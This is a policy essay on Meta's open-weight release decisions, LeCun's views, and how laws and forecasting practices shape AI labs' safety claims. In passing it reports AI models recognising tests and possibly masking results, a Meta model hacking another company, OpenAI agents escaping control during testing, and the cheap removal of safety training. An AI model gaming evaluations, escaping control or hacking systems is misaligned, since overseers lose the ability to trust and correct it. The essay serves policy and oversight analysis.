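| 8 April | Launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's lab, and kept the weights |
| 10 August | Opened Muse Glimmer, a small model, and promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 |
| 2 September | Launched Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would open the weights |
| 12 October | Launched Muse Wonder, its strongest model, again without saying |
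| 15 October | Opened Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open |

### Why did Meta keep Muse Spark closed?

Meta's test results gave it a good safety reason to withhold the weights. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, Meta's researchers judged that without safeguards, the model was likely to be "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. They described this partly as a risk they couldn't rule out, as OpenAI later did with Astra. With safeguards in place, they rated the model "moderate or lower", the level Meta's framework requires for release.

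Those safeguards had three parts:

- Muse Spark refused dangerous requests.
- Meta looked for people who persistently tried to misuse it and deterred them.
- Meta monitored users' behaviour over longer periods.

The last two work only while Meta runs the model, so they no longer apply once someone downloads the weights. The model's tendency to refuse comes with the weights, but users can remove it with further training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities. Meta's best refusal rates, such as 98% on one set of biology requests, also came from testing the complete system, not the model alone. Its researchers limited their conclusion to Muse Spark's use within Meta AI, the company's own assistant.

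The same report includes some contrary evidence. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on what it called bottlenecks, obstacles to carrying out a real attack. Higher scores mean greater ability.

| Bottleneck tests | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
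| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A already matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three measures. Anyone planning a biological attack could have used Model A instead, so withholding Muse Spark prevented less harm than the words "high risk" suggest. The added danger was clearer for chemical weapons. This distinction matters under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, which defines thresholds by how much a model helps someone carry out a threat scenario, and that depends on what they could already get elsewhere.

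On launch day, Meta sounded surer than its researchers did in the report. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) claims that evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose loss-of-control risks. The researchers reached a similar conclusion, but added in a footnote that they couldn't rule out a model sophisticated enough to make its own test results look credible. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model it had examined before. In a follow-up, Meta found that recognizing tests affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none related to dangerous abilities or the launch decision. Muse Spark also gave in to 44.6% of attacks by an AI system that adapted its questions over several turns, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

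Wang's public explanations came later. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) presented its podcast interview of 13 May as the first time he had spoken about the model, five weeks after Meta had withheld the weights. In October he told Bloomberg that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). That rule would have applied to Muse Spark in April, but it doesn't separate safety from competition. "Security" could mean preventing weapons development or protecting Meta's secrets, and a company may withhold a model simply because it performs best.

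### What did Meta publish with the October weights?

In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which is based on version 1.2 from August, not on the model it had withheld in April. Meta's PyTorch team explained in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that the open model had extra safety training to resist misuse without the guardrails of a larger system. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time.

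The PyTorch team added that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as version 1.3. A base model is the result of the first and longest stage of training, before developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Meta didn't say in its announcements whether April's Muse Spark also had that base. This matters because much of a model's knowledge comes from its base, while safety training mainly affects whether the model will share it. If the base was the same, Meta openly released much of the ability it had considered high risk in April and relied on refusals to contain it. If Meta changed the base, the change might have removed dangerous knowledge or made the model more capable.

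Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) includes a short safety case. Meta wrote that it had tested the model for the most severe risks and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It put detailed results in a model card, a shorter document published with the weights, and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

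So on release day, the public had a verdict and a card but not the full report. The dated report on the April model also came out 20 days after launch. If readers had found a serious problem then, Meta could have changed or withdrawn the model, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

In April, Meta wrote of the closed model that "the results demonstrate strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". It used almost the same sentence in October about a model that people outside Meta could now retrain. On the day of the release, the PyTorch team also announced tools for retraining it, which are useful both to honest developers and to anyone who wants to remove the model's refusals.

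OpenAI had shown a more demanding way to test open weights in August 2025, before it released its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's High threshold. Meta's release post doesn't mention such a test, which would help show whether Meta was relying on a lack of dangerous ability or on refusals that a user could remove.

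Zuckerberg also said in August that Meta's independent board would be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The October post refers to Meta's own framework and doesn't mention the board.

### Belief, safety or competition?

Meta's leaders may have made these changes of direction because they believe in openness, because they follow the safety findings, or because they open and close models depending on what helps Meta compete.

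Competition explains the April decision slightly better than safety does. If the New York Times report is right, leaders were considering a closed model in July 2025, nine months before Muse Spark's launch and before they could have had its final test results. Meta's commercial position had also changed. According to Fortune (2026), Meta claimed that Muse Spark matched an earlier Llama model with less than a tenth of the computing power, and credited part of the gain to the new model's architecture. Publishing usable weights would have revealed that architecture to rivals. By the summer, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the company was giving outside developers access through an interface it controlled, so free weights would have competed with its own service.

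But the safety findings were serious enough to justify the same decision and may have determined it. Zuckerberg's 2024 caveat had allowed for this. In June, after testing a version that reasons for longer, Meta still relied on the safeguards it had built for April's model, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026).

In August, Zuckerberg returned to the language of belief. His essay *The Future is for Everyone* called "balance of power" the foundation of safety, close to his 2024 argument. He objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, placed the essay days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, which made its timing awkward.

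But his principle doesn't determine how Meta should release a model. In the essay, he promised everyone free or affordable access to superintelligence, and Meta could provide that through its own apps without releasing any weights. Billions of people would then have access, but Meta would keep the control that he says no single company should have.

Competition explains the timing of the August announcements better than belief does, since Zuckerberg had held similar beliefs in April. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, noted that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that is behind has less to lose by giving models away, and may win over developers whom its rivals charge. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, wrote that openness also gave Meta a political argument for government support. Chinese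 open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot were catching up with the best American models, and Zuckerberg wanted the best open models to be American.

Safety explains less about the August release. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the small model's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". That rating allowed the release under the framework, but it doesn't explain why Meta wanted to release the model. Meta had used distillation to train Glimmer to imitate its closed model, Muse Spark, so that it could share some of Spark's abilities without releasing Spark itself.

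The promise about Muse Spark 1.2 was bolder. Zuckerberg promised to release its weights in the coming weeks, when it was, according to Nolan, Meta's most advanced model on the market. Meta kept the promise about nine weeks later, but by then it had already replaced the model, having launched both Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta wouldn't say at launch whether it would open version 1.3.

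The delay could have had an innocent cause, since Meta needed time for the extra safety training, but safety doesn't easily explain the licence. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a very permissive licence, whereas Muse Spark Open comes with commercial restrictions. These restrictions protect Meta's business because rival companies would comply with them, but they do almost nothing to prevent weapons because terrorists would ignore them.

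Belief still explains some of what Meta released. It opened a model close to the frontier when it could have opened only small ones, which an entirely cynical company might not have done. At Wonder's launch, Wang told Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, that Meta was "still committed to open source". That is true in that the company keeps releasing open models, but not in the sense many readers of the 2024 letter would have understood. Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument could even support a delay, if it gave defenders a head start with the stronger model. But Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a launch for developers and subscribers, who aren't necessarily the people defending hospitals and power grids.

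Kitson suggests another motive, which is that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. This motive is probably minor, because the exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risks, a category that tends to include the most capable models. Models released under a licence with commercial restrictions may not qualify either.

The public evidence favours competition as the main explanation for which models Meta opened and when, though safety is a strong second explanation for what it did in April. The evidence also fits the theory that organizations separate what they say from what they do, although Meta did act on its August promise.

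### What would separate the explanations?

Meta's most capable model tends to be both its most valuable and its most dangerous, so a company that cares only about safety and one that cares only about profit will often withhold the same model. Future cases would be more informative if the two motives favored different decisions.

| What happens next | If belief decides | If safety decides | If competition decides |
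|---|---|---|---|
| Meta replaces Wonder but develops no better safeguards for open weights | It opens Wonder | It keeps Wonder closed if the risk is still high | It opens Wonder, since it has less to lose |
| Meta builds a model that leads the market and poses little danger even after hostile retraining | It opens the model | It sees no reason to keep it closed | It keeps the model closed |
| A Chinese lab opens a model as strong and as dangerous as Wonder | Nothing changes, since Meta would have opened Wonder anyway | It may open Wonder, because doing so adds less danger | It may open Wonder to win back developers |

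The second case would be the best test of commercial motives. The third may be the most likely, but it would be nearly useless for distinguishing safety motives from competitive ones.

Internal records could settle the question sooner. They would show that safety concerns drove the decision if staff planned in March to release Muse Spark's weights and dropped the plan when they got the biology results, but not if the business plan already assumed closed weights before testing began. A record of how likely Meta's leaders privately thought serious misuse of the October weights was would be even better evidence of decision confidence, because neither Zuckerberg's essay nor the framework gives a probability.

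### LeCun's case against language models

Unlike Zuckerberg, whose arguments were about who should have AI, LeCun argued about what kind of AI would work. He founded Meta's research lab, FAIR, in 2013, became chief AI scientist in 2018, and shared that year's Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

Large language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun argued that this method is doomed. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 5,000-token answer has about 0.7%. He said nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

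The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. If a model corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.001%, and the 5,000-token answer has a 95% chance of being right. Models that now work for days on a single problem evidently correct many of their mistakes. LeCun also had arguments that don't depend on the formula, chiefly that text contains too little information about the physical world and that language models can't plan by predicting what their actions will do.

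LeCun was just as certain that AI did not threaten humanity. In June 2023 he told the BBC that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous", and in October 2024 he dismissed them in coarser language to the Wall Street Journal. If language models can't approach human intelligence, as he argued, they can't take over the world, and publishing their weights is much less worrying. He made the case for open models to a US Senate committee in September 2023, so his technical certainty could have affected Meta's release policy as well as its research.

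### What Meta built while he was arguing

Meta didn't follow LeCun's technical advice. Even FAIR built language models. Its researchers released the 175-billion-parameter OPT in May 2022 and also worked on Galactica, a model for scientific writing. Meta released a public demo of Galactica that November and withdrew it after three days. FAIR also built the first Llama, released in February 2023. Later that month, Zuckerberg announced a product group for generative AI, which took over the Llama models.

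LeCun's programme was quite different. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed machines that learn how the world works by watching it, using a design called a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The system hides part of an image or video, turns the visible and hidden parts into abstract summaries, and learns to predict the hidden part's summary from the visible one. Because it predicts a summary and not every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

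LeCun's colleagues at FAIR built this in stages, first for images in 2023 and then for video in 2024. In June 2025 they released V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of a robot arm picking up and placing objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This was progress on LeCun's agenda, but the model was small by Meta's standards. It had about 1.2 billion parameters, while Behemoth, the language model Meta was training in the same period, had nearly two trillion.

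Meta's spending also went the other way. In October 2025, the company expected capital expenditure of $70 billion to $72 billion for the year. That total included computers that rank posts and advertisements, so it doesn't measure what Meta spent on language models. Its decisions about staff are clearer evidence. After Llama 4 disappointed, Zuckerberg set up a new lab to build better language models, put Wang in charge and made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, its chief scientist. LeCun began reporting to Wang. In October, Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR, but spared the team building the next large model.

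LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company based on his own approach. He later told the Financial Times that language models were a dead end for superintelligence, and that some people at Meta would have preferred him not to say so. He remained certain of his view, as did Zuckerberg, who had written in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight".

### One group, the whole company or neither?

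LeCun clearly influenced his own group's research, but his public certainty may not have been what shaped it. He was promoting learning by prediction years before his quarrels over language models, and his 2022 paper came out before ChatGPT made those quarrels famous. His long-held belief could have led to both the public claims and the research. As a senior scientist with his own programme, he could also have directed that research without speaking publicly about it.

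LeCun's public certainty may also have had some influence. It probably attracted researchers who already agreed with him, and it would have made a change of direction embarrassing for the group. Evidence of either effect would have to come from inside FAIR. An example would be researchers dropping a promising language model project because it contradicted what LeCun had been saying.

Some observers have blamed LeCun's scepticism for Meta falling behind in language models. The timing doesn't support this very well, because Llama 3.1 was close to the best closed models in July 2024, when he had been making his case loudly for more than a year. Llama 4, the release that went wrong, came from the product group, which he didn't run. He had also given up the day-to-day management of FAIR in 2018, so he had much less authority than his public profile suggested.

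His views on danger may have had a wider influence. Meta's first safety framework, published in February 2025 while he was chief AI scientist, covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons but not the loss of human control over AI, the danger he mocked most. Meta added a section on loss of control in April 2026, five months after he announced his departure. This is the strongest sign that his certainty might have influenced the whole company, but other changes could explain the addition just as well. California's law on safety frameworks had taken effect by then, and the risks it covers include models that evade their developers' control. Meta was also building more autonomous models, under new leaders.

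The scepticism at the top of Meta continued after LeCun left. In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that he was surprised by how full of doom the discussion was among many people developing AI. By then Meta was testing its models for one of the dangers those people feared.

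## When should a lab's public statements bind it?

A lab should bind itself most firmly to procedures for testing its models and to publishing the results. It can also promise to take particular actions under certain conditions, preferably with someone else judging whether those conditions are met. It shouldn't bind itself to a conclusion, such as that a model will be safe, because that would discourage it from changing its mind. Laws in California and New York now penalize labs for breaking some of these promises, but the penalties are small and could lead labs to make vaguer promises.

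### Why not separate words from decisions completely?

Nobody could rely on anything a lab said if its spokespeople said whatever persuades while a separate group used honest probabilities to decide what to release. A lab might adopt this arrangement to keep its public claims from distorting its decisions.

Punishing labs for breaking promises can make their promises more informative. Suppose half of all labs are careful and would pause a dangerous model, and the other half wouldn't. If labs can break promises without penalty, every lab will promise to pause, and a regulator who hears the promise still has only a 50% chance of dealing with a careful lab. If the threat of punishment deters four in five of the careless labs from promising, the chance rises to 83%.

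Complete separation would also give up the benefits of a promise inside the lab. Anthropic's pause promise, for example, helped get its classifiers built.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of how to make a promise believable. In its example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Refusing to go higher achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer is bluffing. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost $22,000, which is more than the buyer's limit, so the buyer would walk away, and the seller does best to accept $16,000.

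Schelling also noted two weaknesses in such commitments, and both apply to labs. If a person backs a promise with a bet, the third party who took the bet might agree to cancel it. A lab that can rewrite its own safety policy doesn't need anyone's agreement. A person can also stake a reputation on a promise, but this works only if the audience can see both the promise and the outcome. Outsiders can see whether a lab released a model, but not whether it judged the model's danger honestly.

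### Costly signals

Political scientists call this tactic tying one's hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared it with sinking costs. A leader who ties their hands suffers only if they fail to follow through, usually because voters punish broken promises, while a leader who sinks costs spends resources at the start, for example by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, even though this made war more likely. A lab that ties its hands runs a milder version of that risk, because it may have to keep a promise that turns out to be a mistake.

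In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. The report used four categories from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021).

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only for breaking the promise | Publicly committing to test models |
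| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | Building expensive testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, over a period of time | Accounting continuously for the use of AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can recover some of the money | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

The CSET report's example of installment costs was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. Outsiders could see for themselves that Anthropic had given up an early lead. The report compared this favourably with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, although one of its authors, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the reputational costs seriously. The New York Times reported that he considered the report dangerous to the company at a time when the Federal Trade Commission,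 the US consumer protection agency, was investigating it.

But the penalty for breaking a promise also has to be large enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the penalty must exceed what even an aggressive government would expect to gain. Otherwise, that government could make the promise, wait until it had the AI, and then break it. They add that a government's intentions can change, because new people take over or power changes the people already there. Labs have the same two problems, since the reward for going ahead grows as models improve and a new chief executive inherits promises that someone else made.

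Speakers can partly choose the penalty for backing down. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) found that the language US presidents use affects the political damage they suffer for backing down. If a lab's policy lets it revise its commitments, but its staff say that it will never release a dangerous model, the staff have raised the penalty without changing the policy.

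### How a stronger promise can lead to a false report

A high penalty for breaking a promise to pause makes the promise more believable, but it also means the lab loses more if it finds danger. Suppose a lab promises to pause if it finds more than a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and its honest estimate is 40%.

Pausing would cost the lab 10 units. If it carries on and the model is dangerous, the lab itself loses 10 units (the public may lose far more), so carrying on has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4. The lab also loses F units if people learn that it broke its promise. It has three options:

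- Report the danger and pause, at a cost of 10.
- Report the danger and carry on, at a cost of 4 + F.
- Report "not dangerous" and carry on, at a cost of 4 + qF, where q is the chance that somebody exposes the report as false.

The table assumes that q is 10% if nobody outside the lab checks its work, and 80% if a good outside assessor does.

| Penalty F | Report danger and pause | Report danger and carry on | False report, no assessor | False report, with assessor |
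|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 24 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| 70 | 10 | 74 | 11.0 | 60.0 |

With no penalty, the lab has no reason to lie or to pause. Without an assessor, it does best by making a false report at any penalty F between 0 and 60. The promise still looks believable once F is above 6, because a lab that has admitted the danger would then rather pause than carry on. At F = 20, the lab loses 4 fewer units by falsely reporting "not dangerous" than by pausing, but outsiders might think the promise binds it tightly because openly breaking it would lose the lab 24 units.

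In general, pausing honestly leads to the smallest expected loss when the penalty F is greater than 6/q, where 6 is the loss from pausing minus the expected loss from carrying on. F has to exceed 60 without an assessor (q = 0.1) but only 7.5 with one (q = 0.8).

Staff can produce a false report without lying if they choose an easier test, or double-check only the alarming results, and sincerely conclude that the model is fine. These mistakes are harder to expose than lies, which makes q smaller and the necessary penalty larger.

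Very large penalties also hurt honest labs. If 5% of honest "not dangerous" reports later look like broken promises, an honest lab loses an average of 3 units per report under a penalty of 60, and about 0.4 under a penalty of 7.5. With an assessor, a penalty that honest labs can tolerate is therefore enough to make honesty the better choice.

Outside assessors don't automatically reach 80%. If the lab chooses the assessor, limits what they see or can veto their report, q might be 30%, and the penalty would have to exceed 20. There is good evidence from another industry that an assessor's independence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a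 randomized experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. An assessment of an AI model is harder to recheck than a chimney reading, because experts may disagree about how dangerous a model is even when they have the same evidence.

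A lab could also let the assessor's finding trigger the pause, whatever its own staff conclude. Its staff could then write down 40% without setting off the pause themselves. They would still have a reason to withhold evidence from the assessor, so this works only if the assessor has good access.

### What should a lab bind itself to?

In the example, the lab binds an action, the pause. It could instead bind itself to a conclusion, a procedure or a disclosure.

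| What the lab binds | Example | Main argument for it | Extra cost of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conclusion | "Our next model will be safe to release in June" | Customers and governments can plan around it | High, because the lab has to retract it |
| An action | "We will pause if the model can do this" | It protects people directly | High if the action is expensive and the lab judges the model itself |
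| A procedure | "Outside testers will have the model for 30 days before release" | Outsiders can check it, and it applies whatever the result | Almost none |
| A disclosure | "We will publish our estimate, good or bad" | Outsiders can respond even if the lab doesn't | Some embarrassment and lost business |

Binding a lab to a conclusion distorts its risk estimate most directly, because each new piece of bad evidence makes the promise harder to keep. It is reasonable to argue that a company should stand behind its claims. A lab can do so by accepting responsibility for harm without committing itself in advance to the view that harm is unlikely, just as a carmaker can promise to repair faults under warranty without promising that there won't be any.

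The public ultimately cares about what a lab does. A lab that tests its models carefully, publishes a frightening result and releases the model anyway hasn't protected anyone. But a promise of expensive action creates the incentive in the example, especially if the trigger depends on the lab's judgement. OpenAI's promise about Critical models has this weakness, because OpenAI decides both whether a model is Critical and whether its safeguards are sufficient. A trigger that leaves less to judgement, such as a score on a test that outsiders run, reduces the problem, but the test can become obsolete within months, as many AI tests have.

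Binding a lab to a procedure distorts its estimates least. Thirty days of outside testing requires the same work whether the results are good or bad, so it gives staff no reason to prefer either. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's finding that people think more self-critically when they are accountable for how they reached a judgement rather than for its outcome. But a lab can follow every step and still make a reckless decision, and over time the steps may become a formality.

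A promise to disclose falls in between. If publishing the 40% estimate costs the lab 1 unit in lost business, the incentive to shade it is a sixth as strong as the one the pause creates. The lab could reduce this cost by reporting the estimate privately to a regulator, but the public couldn't then check the report.

A lab would probably do best to commit to a strict procedure, firmly promise to publish, and tie its promised actions to an outside assessor's finding. It could then revise its own probability estimate freely. Committing only to the procedure and publication would distort the estimate slightly less, but it would give people less assurance that the lab would act on it.

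### What the law requires in California, New York and the EU

A lab that breaks a promise can now face legal penalties as well as a damaged reputation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

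SB 53 also forbids a company from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The reasonableness requirement matters because people who have persuaded themselves that a model is safe may be sincere but unreasonable.

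The law defines catastrophe narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law might not cover a boast that a model is the world's most aligned, but it would clearly cover a claim that a model couldn't help anyone build such a weapon.

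SB 53 makes a lab's promises enforceable but lets the lab decide most of what to promise. It requires a framework describing how the lab approaches capability thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but it doesn't say where the thresholds should be or when a lab has to pause. It also doesn't require outside audits. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required them annually, starting in 2030 so that the young AI auditing industry had time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

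Only the state attorney general can enforce these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators had reduced it from $10 million, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the penalties. If a false report would save a lab $100 million by avoiding a pause and had an 80% chance of being exposed, the penalty would have to exceed $125 million to make the report unprofitable on average. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the law probably influences labs more through bad publicity and the evidence it gives investigators and employees.

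New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its rule on public claims is almost identical to California's. But the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) calls for frameworks that describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, whereas California asks only how the company approaches it. A vague framework is therefore riskier in New York. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), down from the original $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state seems to intend to enforce the law, since the attorney general has set up an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

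The EU's AI Act focuses less on what labs tell the public. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Companies that follow a voluntary code of practice to help show compliance send their safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries only in some cases. The act penalizes misleading information only when a company gives it to regulators who have asked for it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much more than in either American state. These rules may encourage candour with regulators, but they do little about exaggerated marketing.

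### The FTC inquiry and the suit against OpenAI

Older laws on deceptive business practices apply to a much wider range of claims. The FTC can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaches it.

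*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating both labs. In October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed them over possible consumer protection violations, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation could easily cover the labs' public claims, since the FTC can compare a lab's description of its safeguards with the records of an incident. But the agency hasn't publicly identified any statement it considers deceptive.

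California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, is a clearer case. The state attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI had also described robust monitoring and secure test environments. The complaint calls these assurances "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public" because OpenAI allegedly broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

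The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The nuisance claim concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created, and the state could win on it even if OpenAI had never made public assurances. The assurances matter most to the unfair competition claim.

No court has tested any of this yet. In the complaint, the Attorney General of California blames OpenAI's lapses on a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and doesn't argue that the company's public confidence caused them. This is closer to the explanation that commercial pressure produces both the confident claims and the risky decisions.

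### Does liability make labs more accurate or only vaguer?

No known study has measured how these laws affect what AI labs say. The LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the rule on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A commenter added that saying nothing in interviews and blog posts is probably the safest course.

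Research on companies and their investors gives some support to this worry. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, found that companies provided less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that American technology companies issued more forecasts after a 1995 law protected forecasts that came with proper warnings. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might have a similar effect, if labs trust the courts to apply it generously.

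When a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, however, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which the state keeps confidential. Even if a lab stops its executives from discussing catastrophe on podcasts, it still has to address the subject in its reports. This will probably make official documents more careful and interviews blander.

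Official documents can be vague too. It is hard to prove a lab wrong for calling a risk "low", but the attorney general can check whether it put a particular safeguard in place by the date it promised. Lawyers may therefore prefer frameworks with few specific promises. Stating a probability shouldn't carry much more legal risk than using an adjective, because one bad outcome doesn't make an 8% estimate false. The legal risk arises if the lab publishes 2% while its own staff are writing 8%, and the law ought to punish that kind of gap.

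The suit against OpenAI shows that liability can both prompt disclosure and discourage it. The attorney general says OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that might never have come out without an investigation. But the complaint accuses the company of refusing to give details and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

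Liability could also affect decision confidence directly. Private estimates help people decide on a release, but a prosecutor would want to compare them with the lab's public claims, so a cautious lawyer might advise staff not to write the estimates down. SB 53 requires labs to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to record probability estimates.

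## Which practices keep public claims from distorting decisions?

The most promising safeguard, and the one that takes the least effort, is for the people involved in a release decision to write down their own probabilities before anyone drafts a public claim. Prediction markets, sincere dissenters and outside reviewers can also reveal unwelcome evidence, but the lab's leaders can usually ignore them or shut them down. No known study has tested any of these practices on an AI lab's release decisions, so the evidence comes from other companies and from experiments.

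### Recording private forecasts first

An organization can ask everyone involved in a release decision to separately estimate probabilities for the same few questions, such as whether outsiders will get around the model's safeguards within 90 days of release. Someone with no stake in the launch keeps the answers. If the chief executive later talks as though the risk were 2%, the board can check whether the people who tested the model gave a higher figure, such as 8%.

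This doesn't prevent self-persuasion, but it makes a change of mind visible. People are bad at noticing such changes unaided. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their answers, the students tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An executive could similarly come to believe they had always thought a model was safe.

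The lab has to collect the forecasts early. Debaters shifted their beliefs within 15 minutes of starting to prepare, so a forecast made on the morning of the launch may already reflect a similar shift.

People can also cling to an estimate once they have written it down, as Deutsch and Gerard's students did, and a first guess about a new model will often be wrong. A lab should therefore schedule a second round of estimates after the final tests and expect people to revise their answers. It should also hide respondents' names from managers, or staff will write what their managers want to read. Hiding names doesn't protect the lab in a lawsuit, because a court could still demand the file.

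### Prediction markets inside companies

In a prediction market, staff trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if something happens. If a contract pays $1 when a product ships by June and trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of that at about 70%. An engineer who knows the product is late can profit by selling, without having to tell the boss. Markets therefore mainly counter people's tendency to filter out bad news before it reaches senior leaders.

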